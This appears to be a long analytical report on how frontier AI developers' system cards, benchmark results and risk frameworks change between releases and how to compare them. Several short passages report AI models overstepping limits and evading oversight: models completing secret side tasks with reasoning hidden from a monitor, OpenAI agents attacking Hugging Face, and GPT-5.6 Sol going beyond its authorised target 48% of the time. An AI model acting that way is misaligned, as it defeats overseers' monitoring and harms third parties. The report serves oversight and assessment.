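OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has a similar structure. Its web page has only a date, a title and a link to the card, so anyone who checks only that page would miss most of the eleven items. OpenAI updated the card on 24 April, a day after publication, to add information on safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in its API (the service through which other companies build on its models). That information belongs under the last item, the other steps taken to fulfil the framework. For Google, Meta and xAI, all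 eleven items remain unchecked and should stay blank in any dataset.

### How Anthropic's cards have changed

Anthropic has changed the order of topics in its system cards during the year. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 opened with an abstract that described the model's capabilities first and its safety tests second. By May, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 opened with an executive summary that put the RSP evaluations first, and the cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 followed the same order.

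The section numbering has changed too. In the Opus 4.6 card, the score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, was in section 2.19.2. The Hub now directs readers to section 8 for the capabilities of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A script that extracted section 2 from every card would return benchmark scores for February and something else for September. The information is still there, but an assessor has to match sections by content rather than number.

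Anthropic has also put some of its risk analysis in separate documents. It published a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February and then added links to it in the model's card, which had been out since at least 6 February. SB 53 requires only a summary at release, so the full analysis may come later. But an assessor who saved only the first edition of the card would have no link to the report.

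By September the separate document was no longer tied to one model. For its overall finding on alignment risk, the Opus 5.5 card refers to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published before the model's release. The Hub entries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cite the same report. A periodic report saves Anthropic from repeating an analysis for each model, but its publication dates don't line up with model releases.

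Anthropic's cards described alignment risk as very low for Sonnet 5 in June and as low for Opus 5.5 in September. On the Hub, Anthropic explains that it raised its estimate in the August report because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. A reader who saw only the two ratings might attribute the rise to the newer model.

The Hub makes models easy to look up one at a time but harder to compare. It presents "select" safety evaluations, and the selection differs between models. The entry for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the entry for Haiku 5.5 covers election integrity and safety when the model acts as an agent. Even where the entries discuss similar tests, Anthropic gives a number for one model and a verbal comparison for another:

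| Measure on the Hub | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 169.12 | 167.93 | "well below Opus 5.5" |
| Secret side tasks completed with reasoning hidden from the monitor | 49% on one test | Less often than Opus 5.5 | 6% on the same test |

Anthropic refers readers to the full cards for its complete published results, so a number missing from the Hub's table may still appear in a card. An assessor should use the Hub as an index and take the data from the cards.

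### Corrections after release

Anthropic has corrected several cards after publishing them. Most of the edits are small, but some affect values or test conditions that a time series would use.

| Card | Edit | Consequence for a series |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | MMMU-Pro score changed from 70.7% to 70.6% | The recorded value changes |
| Opus 4.6 | A commitment on "all future models" became one on "all future frontier models" | The commitment covers fewer models |
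| Mythos Preview | Anthropic removed a quotation that came from Opus 4.6 | An observation attached to the wrong model disappears |
| Opus 4.8 | "a 1M token limit" became "an unlimited token budget" | The description of a test's conditions changes |

The last correction matters most for comparing models. A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a task, and a larger budget may allow a higher score. Anyone who had copied the original conditions would have compared later models against the wrong limit, even if the score was right. In a related correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic renamed its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, because readers could have confused it with the public version.

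Anthropic said the narrower wording in the Opus 4.6 card matched its original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. An assessor with only the first edition would have recorded a broader promise than Anthropic intended.

At least three Anthropic files, each at a different address, have the title "System Card: Claude Opus 4.6" and the date February 2026. The first has no changelog, the second lists changes up to 10 February, and the third adds another score correction, dated 17 February. A citation that gives only the title and month could refer to any of them.

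*Silent Updates* (2026) includes a scorecard for changes to AI models after release. Its criteria are whether a user can pin an exact version, whether a changelog exists and whether the changelog is machine-readable. The same criteria can be applied to documents. The later editions of the Opus 4.6 card have a changelog, but the title and date don't identify an exact version.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, found that by 14 July Anthropic had added a changelog to the Sonnet 5 card listing earlier updates. Someone who downloaded the card after an update but before the changelog appeared could have had altered text with no notice that it had changed.

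Changelogs can also be incomplete. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what changed. By a strict standard, the accounts did not identify 64% of material changes. Zhu left out system cards, and AI models did much of the classification with no second human coder, so the figure can't be applied to system cards. It is still a good reason to compare the full text of two editions instead of relying on the changelog.

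### Changes at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's documents are harder to track because it uses more than one name for them. It published system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, but its May framework uses the title "Safety and Security Model Report". If OpenAI uses the new title for later models, a search for system cards will miss those reports.

Automated tracking only partly solves the problem. In September, ConductAtlas flagged a change to the web page for the GPT-5.5 card and rated it low in severity. OpenAI had changed only the list of suggested reading. The tracker compared nine sentences before and after, so it was checking the short web page and not the card it links to. A monitor set up this way will report trivial edits and could miss a rewritten risk finding in the card.

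A summary score can hide how much a developer's disclosures change between releases, as Meta's older Llama models show. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers disclosed about pretraining, the initial training of a model on large amounts of data. Developers received one point for each disclosure requirement they met. Meta's score rose from 6 for Llama 2 to 8 for Llama 3.1 because it met four requirements it had not met before and no longer met two that it had.

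Meta's score for disclosing how it processed its data went from 3 for Llama 1 to 0 for Llama 2 and back to 3 for Llama 3.1. Its score for disclosing how it acquired the data fell from 2 to 1 to 0 across the same three models, and the breakdown of named sources in the Llama 1 documents did not return. An assessor who compared only Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 would miss the drop in the processing score, and one who stopped at Llama 2 would think the drop was permanent.

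The same problem can occur when the total doesn't change. The open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three disclosures and lost three. *What Carries Forward?* reports 28 gains and 38 losses across all 24 of its comparisons. A loss means that the later model's documents lack a disclosure made for the earlier model. It doesn't prove that the developer withdrew an earlier document or changed its practices.

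This evidence concerns training data and models from before SB 53, so it can't show how often risk findings disappear from transparency reports. The same method can still be applied to those reports, with an assessor recording each statutory item separately for every release. This is necessary because a report can get longer, or its total can stay the same, even when it omits an important item that was previously included.

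Comparisons of format work best between cards from the same developer. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the cards of 500 popular open-weight models. They found that a card's style depended mainly on who had made the model, while popularity explained almost none of the variation in how detailed the cards were. The sample wasn't chosen to represent models covered by SB 53, but differences between two companies' cards may likewise reflect house style more than differences between their models.

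### When information moves and when it is lost

A format change removes an observation from the record if no public document still contains the same statement about the same model. Most of the changes to Anthropic's cards have only made data harder to find. The benchmark scores moved from section 2 to section 8, and the overall alignment finding is still in the card, although much of the reasoning is in the Risk Report.

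References to other models are a harder case. Anthropic describes the chemical and biological safeguards for Haiku 5.5 as the same ones it used for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A reader can look them up in those models' documents, but if Anthropic later edited the Opus 5 documents, it could change the apparent safeguards of Haiku 5.5 without editing the Haiku 5.5 card. An assessor should copy the description into the record for each model and note its source.

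Inferring a conclusion from another model's results is different from testing the model itself. Anthropic used only automated tests to check whether Haiku 5.5 could help with chemical and biological weapons. It left out the tests with human experts and participants because the model wasn't at the frontier. That may be sensible, since Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 on the automated tests, but the Haiku record has no results from human testing.

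Documents can also disappear after publication. Zhu found that Anthropic's FCF went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 and that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that hosts it. Anthropic's changelog describes the revisions, but readers can't check it against the old texts. Unless someone saved copies, the public can no longer read the exact rules behind the assessments of early 2026, although the results are still in the cards.

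Archives can prevent some of these losses. Zhu recovered fourteen files from the Internet Archive but couldn't retrieve three framework versions known to have existed. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had changed a framework without giving it a new address or version label. SB 53 requires developers to retain for five years any information they redact, but section 22757.12 doesn't require them to keep earlier editions of a transparency report online.

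## Can stated capabilities be compared from one version to the next?

Developers describe what a model can do in three kinds of statement. A benchmark score comes from a standard test that outsiders can often run too. A dangerous-capability result comes from testing whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into computer systems, and the developer may be the only one able to repeat the test. A verbal judgement is a conclusion in words, like the heading "The world's best computer use model" in OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

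Verbal judgements are the hardest to compare because they can at most rank models. OpenAI could truthfully use that heading for five flagship models in a row, and readers would learn that each one beat its rivals but not how much it improved on the one before. Ratings against capability thresholds are also judgements, and they depend on the developer's framework too.

Two scores are comparable only if both tests used the same tasks, scoring rule, test software, reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), available tools, number of attempts, and safeguard setting (on or off). Figures published in 2026 show how much these conditions can affect scores.

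### Test software, reasoning effort and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The fewer actions the model needs compared with people, the higher its score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives Astra two headline scores from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The main difference is the harness, which is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

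| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores differ in effort as well as harness: 62.7% is from the "max" setting and 99.9% is from "high". When both harnesses are set to "high", their scores differ by 45 points. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but barely affects them in the other. Even in the Standard harness, more effort doesn't always help, and Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. An assessor therefore can't estimate the score for a missing setting by assuming that scores rise smoothly with effort.

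TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, mixed up the two harnesses. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the model's gain was about 55 points, still very large, rather than 92.

The effect of a harness depends on the model and the tasks, so subtracting a fixed allowance for it wouldn't solve the problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games, a gain of 25 points. Astra gained 37 points on a different, semi-private set of games, which brought it almost to 100% and left little room for a larger gain.

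OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings it uses in its own products. In the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and eventually could no longer see its earliest moves, so it had to keep working out the game again. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface gives the fairest comparison between companies. A constant harness is better for tracking change from one version to the next, though OpenAI's case is stronger for estimating what customers can do with a model. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores with clear labels, so an assessor can keep a separate series for each.

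Access to tools raises a similar problem. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If a developer let one version run code during testing but not its successor, a change in score could come from the model or the tools.

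### Attempts, safeguards and scoring rules

According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's launch figures for Astra include a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how compiled software operates. If attempts at each task are independent, Astra's average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70%, if all the tasks are equally hard (1 − 0.3^4 ≈ 0.992), to 99.2%. If an earlier model succeeded in 80% of single attempts, a reader who compared that figure with 99.2% would see an improvement even if Astra were worse.

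Safeguards can also differ between the models in a single comparison. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Informed by that attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without its production safeguards, but does not specify in the same sentence whether Astra did. If Astra's safeguards were on, they could explain part of the drop.

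A different scoring rule can even reverse the direction of a change. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate a computer. Its results use either full credit, which counts only finished tasks, or partial credit, which also counts progress on unfinished ones. Suppose one model finishes four tasks out of ten and gets halfway through the other six, while its successor finishes five and makes no progress on the rest. The score rises from 40% to 50% under full credit but falls from 70% to 50% under partial credit.

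| | Full credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 70% |
| Newer model | 50% | 50% |

The newer model scores ten points higher under one scoring rule and twenty points lower under the other. A developer that switched from partial to full credit between the two releases would report a fall from 70% to 50%, even though both models' results were correct.

Some scores also depend on a statistical model. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI model should complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results:

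chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March, METR (2026) explained that its software had mistakenly penalised steep curves, making every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, the shallower curve crossed the 50% line too far to the right, so their horizons were too long. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

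According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February and made the correction on 3 March. The correction needed no new test runs, and no AI model had changed. Horizons copied for those two models in the eleven days between don't belong in the same series as later figures. A developer that quotes an outside score in a system card would have to edit the card whenever the score is corrected.

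### Benchmarks that stop working

Keeping a test the same doesn't guarantee comparable scores, because newer models may have been trained on the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from public code repositories. A model proposes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether it works. Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when announcing new models until 23 February, when OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same.

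OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required function names or checked for features that the problem descriptions didn't mention.

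That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could legitimately pass them, the highest meaningful score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Much of the remaining gap to 100% may therefore have come from faulty problems, though a reader might have taken the best score's rise of only six points in six months as a sign that progress in coding was slowing.

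The second reason is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce specific details of some problems or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, and the size of either effect can change from one version to the next.

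OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The company's automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers identified 249.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the best model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' higher count. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The rise probably reflects real improvement, but the scores don't show how much.

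A developer that followed OpenAI's advice would have ended one series of coding scores in February and lost its replacement about five months later. Outside records of the same benchmark have breaks too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its test software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark flawed.

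### How often published results include the test settings

An assessor can adjust for a changed condition only if the developer reported it. To examine how often such conditions are reported, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) built a system that collects published results and flags missing information. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what a good report should contain and interviewed 12 practitioners (ten, according to the abstract). They then combined existing databases into a collection of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

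On 4 June 2026 the collection held 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5. Of these, 202 lacked at least one of two basic settings: temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum number of tokens it may generate. Across the whole collection, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one required setting. Entries for tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, must also include the evaluation plan and limits, but these were missing from every entry.

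The GPT-5 figure doesn't measure compliance with SB 53. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the law took effect, and the law doesn't require developers to report these settings. Only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI, so most of the omissions were in reports by others. The database also includes only what contributors and software extracted, so it may lack settings that a system card gave.

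More direct evidence on developers comes from 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Missing settings can hide real differences. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A successor that scored 95% would look better or worse than GPT-5 depending on which score a reader used.

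Developers' own documents don't always give the test conditions alongside the main score. OpenAI opens its launch announcement for Astra with scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, without mentioning which ARC-AGI-3 harness it used. The announcement isn't the transparency report, but people are most likely to copy these scores. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 describes the token budget for a test, but Anthropic had to correct the description after publication.

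### Linking an old series to a new one

When a method has to change, an assessor can sometimes link the old and new scores if at least one model has been scored with both methods. The difference between that model's two scores estimates the effect of the change, and the assessor uses it to convert the other old scores.

In its January update, for example, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, and moved to new test software. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 on the new one, so multiplying an old score by 320 / 289, or about 1.11, gives an estimate on the new scale. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 114 minutes on the old suite and has no new score, so its estimate would be about 126 minutes.

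Time horizons grow by multiplication, so a ratio suits them better than a difference. Adding Opus 4.5's extra 31 minutes to an early GPT-4 model's horizon of 8.5 minutes would give almost 40 minutes, but METR's new estimate for that model was 3.6 minutes.

With only Opus 4.5 in the overlap, an assessor would have no way to tell how reliable the link was. A single ratio combines the general effect of the new method with anything peculiar to that model and with chance variation between runs. Estimating the error requires seeing how much the ratio varies from model to model. METR published scores on both suites for several others:

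| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | New / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

Among the five newer models, the ratio ranges from 1.07 to 1.55, which would put Opus 4.1 between 122 and 177 minutes, so the estimate of 126 was far less certain than it looked. The link fails completely for the GPT-4 models, because their horizons went down. All these figures predate METR's March correction, so an assessor shouldn't combine them with later ones.

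Converting old scores with a single factor can also hide a change in the trend. Multiplying every old score by 1.11 raises the whole series but leaves its growth rate the same. But when METR measured the models again, the older models' scores fell and the newer models' scores rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

When several things change at once, their effects are difficult to separate. METR tested Opus 4.5 with the new software on the old tasks and got a horizon of 270 minutes. The new software seems to have lowered this model's horizon by 7%, and the new tasks seem to have raised it by 19%. But the new software appeared to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by 34% and lower o3's by 17%. METR attributes most of the overall change between the two suites to the tasks and to chance.

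Percentages need a different scale, especially near 100. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 95% on its replacement. The ratio is 1.056, and applying it to another model's old score of 97% gives an impossible 102%. Adding the five-point difference gives 102% as well. Statisticians avoid this by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

- the linking model's odds go from 90/10 = 9 to 95/5 = 19, so the link is 19 / 9, or about 2.11;
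- the other model's odds of 97/3 = 32.3 become 68.3, which converts back to 98.6%.

This method still works only if the new test changes the odds by the same factor for every model. It also fails at 100%, where the odds are infinite. OpenAI therefore can't use Astra's 100% on ExploitBench to link that test to a harder one, however many models it compares.

### Saturation and retesting older models

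A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Willison lists two of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, one saturated and one not. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra, which gives only a lower limit on the improvement. On ExploitGym, it rose from 30.3% to 42.4%, so the test can still measure further improvement.

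A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models, since two that both score near zero could still differ considerably. On ARC-AGI-3, in the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. A developer whose models improve this fast may get only a few informative scores from a benchmark before needing a new one.

Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but the length of METR's tasks limits how long a horizon it can reliably measure. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described its expanded task suite as "nearly saturated". The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

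Near a test's upper limit, a score depends more on how the evaluator analyses the results. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but using only the private tasks would reduce it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did. The estimate fell to 9 hours, because fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A later model could therefore get a lower estimate because it had improved on easy tasks.

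When developers introduce a new test, the best available way to keep results comparable is to retest older models on it. If a new report scores the new model and its predecessor under the same conditions, the difference between their scores estimates how much the model changed. If the predecessor's earlier report used the old test, the difference between the predecessor's old and new scores estimates how much the measurement changed.

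On METR's old task suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's. On the new suite, it was 1.5 times as long, so even a fair comparison applies only to a particular set of tasks. Comparing GPT-5's old score of 138 minutes with Opus 4.5's new score of 320 minutes would mix the two suites and give a ratio of 2.3.

OpenAI's results for Sol and Astra on its new test are a retest of this kind, but they would be more useful if OpenAI had reported the safeguards for both. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, does something similar independently. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* charts models back to GPT-4o, and CAIS checked its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This links CAIS's results to OpenAI's own, though it doesn't fix the benchmark's broken tasks.

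SB 53 doesn't require developers to retest earlier models, and outsiders can't always do so. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Developers can normally still run models they have withdrawn from sale. If they reported scores for three earlier models on each new test, an assessor could link that test to earlier ones and estimate the linking error, provided none of the three models scored close to 0% or 100%.

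## Can risk findings be compared when the frameworks behind them change?

A developer makes a risk finding by comparing a model with a threshold in its framework. If one report rates a model "High" and the next rates its successor "Critical", the successor may be more dangerous, but the developer may also have changed its tests or definitions. Running the new test on the older model can reveal the effect of a change in tests. To find the effect of a new definition, an assessor needs the text of both versions of the framework.

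Meta has changed how a "high" risk rating affects a model's release. Under version 1.1 of its framework, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model externally if it rated the model's risk as "high". Zhu found that version 2, from April 2026, permits release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. The older rule kept models rated "high" out of any series of release reports. If a "high" rating now appears in a Meta report, it could be because the rule changed, even if Meta had built equally dangerous models before.

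A framework's version number doesn't always identify the definitions it used. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different text but kept the version number. The first text covered models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of existing frontier models, and the second covered only those that exceeded them. Meta's condition for withholding a model also changed, from making a catastrophic outcome possible to making a "threat scenario" possible. An assessor should therefore save the file and record its date.

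### Five developers' scales

The five developers use different labels and also measure different things, as their approaches to biological weapons show.

| Developer | Labels | What the rating measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2 | Which class of chemical or biological weapon the model could help with | CB-1 covers known weapons, CB-2 novel ones |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | What the model lets people do, or can do alone | High: a novice could create a known threat |
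| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Whether the model could add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 1: groups with low to medium resources could do more harm than without generative AI |
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical | How far the model advances a listed threat scenario | A small, low-skilled group could succeed at complex laboratory work |
| xAI, December 2025 | No named levels | How the model responds to requests | It answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

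The Google and Meta examples use wording that METR collected in December 2025, before both companies revised their frameworks in April 2026. METR also quotes Microsoft's 2025 framework, in which a model counts as "critical" if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI would probably call a similar ability "High".

Conversion between the scales fails for a deeper reason than vocabulary. Consider two invented models:

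| Invented model | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A helps novices make a known agent that couldn't cause harm on a severe scale | High | Below level 1 |
| B helps experienced groups with modest funds cause severe harm with a known agent, but is useless to novices | Below High | Level 1 |

Based on the published wording, OpenAI would rank model A above model B, and Google would rank B above A. No conversion table can reconcile these rankings, because a single scale can't put the two models in both orders. An assessor can still record that two companies' models each crossed a threshold, but not which model is more dangerous.

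OpenAI uses two scales. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a capability as "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses a scale from Tier 1 to Tier 3. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. The match is less certain for other risks, so an assessor should record the label OpenAI used and mark any conversion as an inference.

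The definition of High for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's assistance against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes findings easier to compare over time. Tier 1 instead compares the model with publicly available information, which grows every year, so a model could move down towards Tier 1's "minimal advantage" because other sources had improved.

Whole categories can also disappear. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion, but version 2 dropped it in April 2025. The blogger thezvi criticised the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and was not convinced by OpenAI's argument that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. A related risk, "harmful manipulation", appeared in the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no tiers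 for it. A series of persuasion ratings would therefore end in 2025, with no later tiers to connect it to. Secondary sources can obscure this change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the Preparedness Framework's risk areas 16 months after OpenAI had removed it.

### xAI's numerical limits

In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI set two numerical limits for deploying a model:

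- the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry;
- its dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The second limit is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. Neither limit measures dangerous capability. A new Grok model could know far more about pathogens than the last one and still answer fewer restricted questions because xAI had improved its filters. But readers could have tracked the same behaviour from one version to the next, as long as xAI kept the same questions and published the rates.

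The next version of the framework took effect on 30 June 2026 and has neither limit. xAI now judges whether each risk is acceptable, with what it calls "a margin of security". The framework mentions tiers for each category of risk but doesn't set them out. It also no longer names the tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill listed in December, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench. If xAI had reported a 2% answer rate under the first framework and "acceptable" risk under the second, a reader could not tell whether the model had improved.

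xAI's account of cyber risk changed as well. In December it cited outside assessments that its models were less capable at offensive hacking than a human professional, and it relied on training them to refuse harmful requests. In June it described "frontier models" as already able to give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring. The later statement is about frontier models in general, so it doesn't establish whether any particular Grok model had overtaken a human professional.

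Zhu counted 44 material changes between these two versions and found no published explanation of them from xAI. SB 53's duty to justify material modifications was already in force. The statute doesn't define "material", and Zhu applies the term to individual commitments, not the whole framework, so the count alone doesn't prove a violation. But the later version dropped the only numerical limits on deployment, which is hard to call minor.

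The Future of Life Institute's July index recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Microsoft's 2025 framework argued instead that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Quantitative thresholds are better for comparison over time, but only if the test behind them stays the same. A limit of 1 in 20, for example, can become stricter or looser when the developer changes the test questions.

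### "Reached", "treated as reached" and "cannot rule out"

Two findings under the same definition can still express different degrees of certainty. Suppose a framework puts a threshold at 60 on some scale of dangerous ability. Tests seldom give an exact value, so the developer has a range of plausible ones:

| Plausible range | Finding |
|---|---|
| 50 to 58 | Not reached |
| 40 to 65 | Cannot rule out |
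| 62 to 70 | Reached |

"Treated as reached" describes a decision about safeguards. A developer that cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold may apply the stricter safeguards. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

This is sensible for safety but makes ratings hard to compare over time. Suppose a developer tests one model roughly, gets a range of 40 to 65, and treats it as High. It then tests the successor more thoroughly and gets 50 to 58. The successor is rated below High, although its midpoint is slightly higher (54 against 52.5). A reader who saw only the ratings would think the danger had fallen.

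More models may also receive precautionary ratings because a test has become too easy, whatever their real ability. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove that it has. Once models get top marks on such a test, it can no longer rule the threshold out. OpenAI also treats a model's result in a single round of testing as a lower bound on its ability, since better tools or prompting may later draw out more.

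An assessor therefore needs one column for what the developer found and another for what it did in response. If the developer reports only that a model "is High", the assessor should mark the first column as uncertain.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings in 2026 went through all three kinds of statement:

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
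| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August | Astra, before release | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September | Astra | Meets Critical |

Sam Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex, the model at the centre of the SB 53 dispute, had reached High, but OpenAI's formal rating was more tentative. The model's true ability may have been below the threshold, so the first entry in the series is best read as "possibly High".

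OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first finding on Astra the day after the company reached it, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. According to Help Net Security, this was a preliminary assessment, and OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. In February OpenAI gave a model a higher rating as a precaution, while in August it tightened its controls on Astra without yet changing the rating. A dataset with a single column for ratings would make these two decisions look less alike than they were.

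By September, after more tests, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

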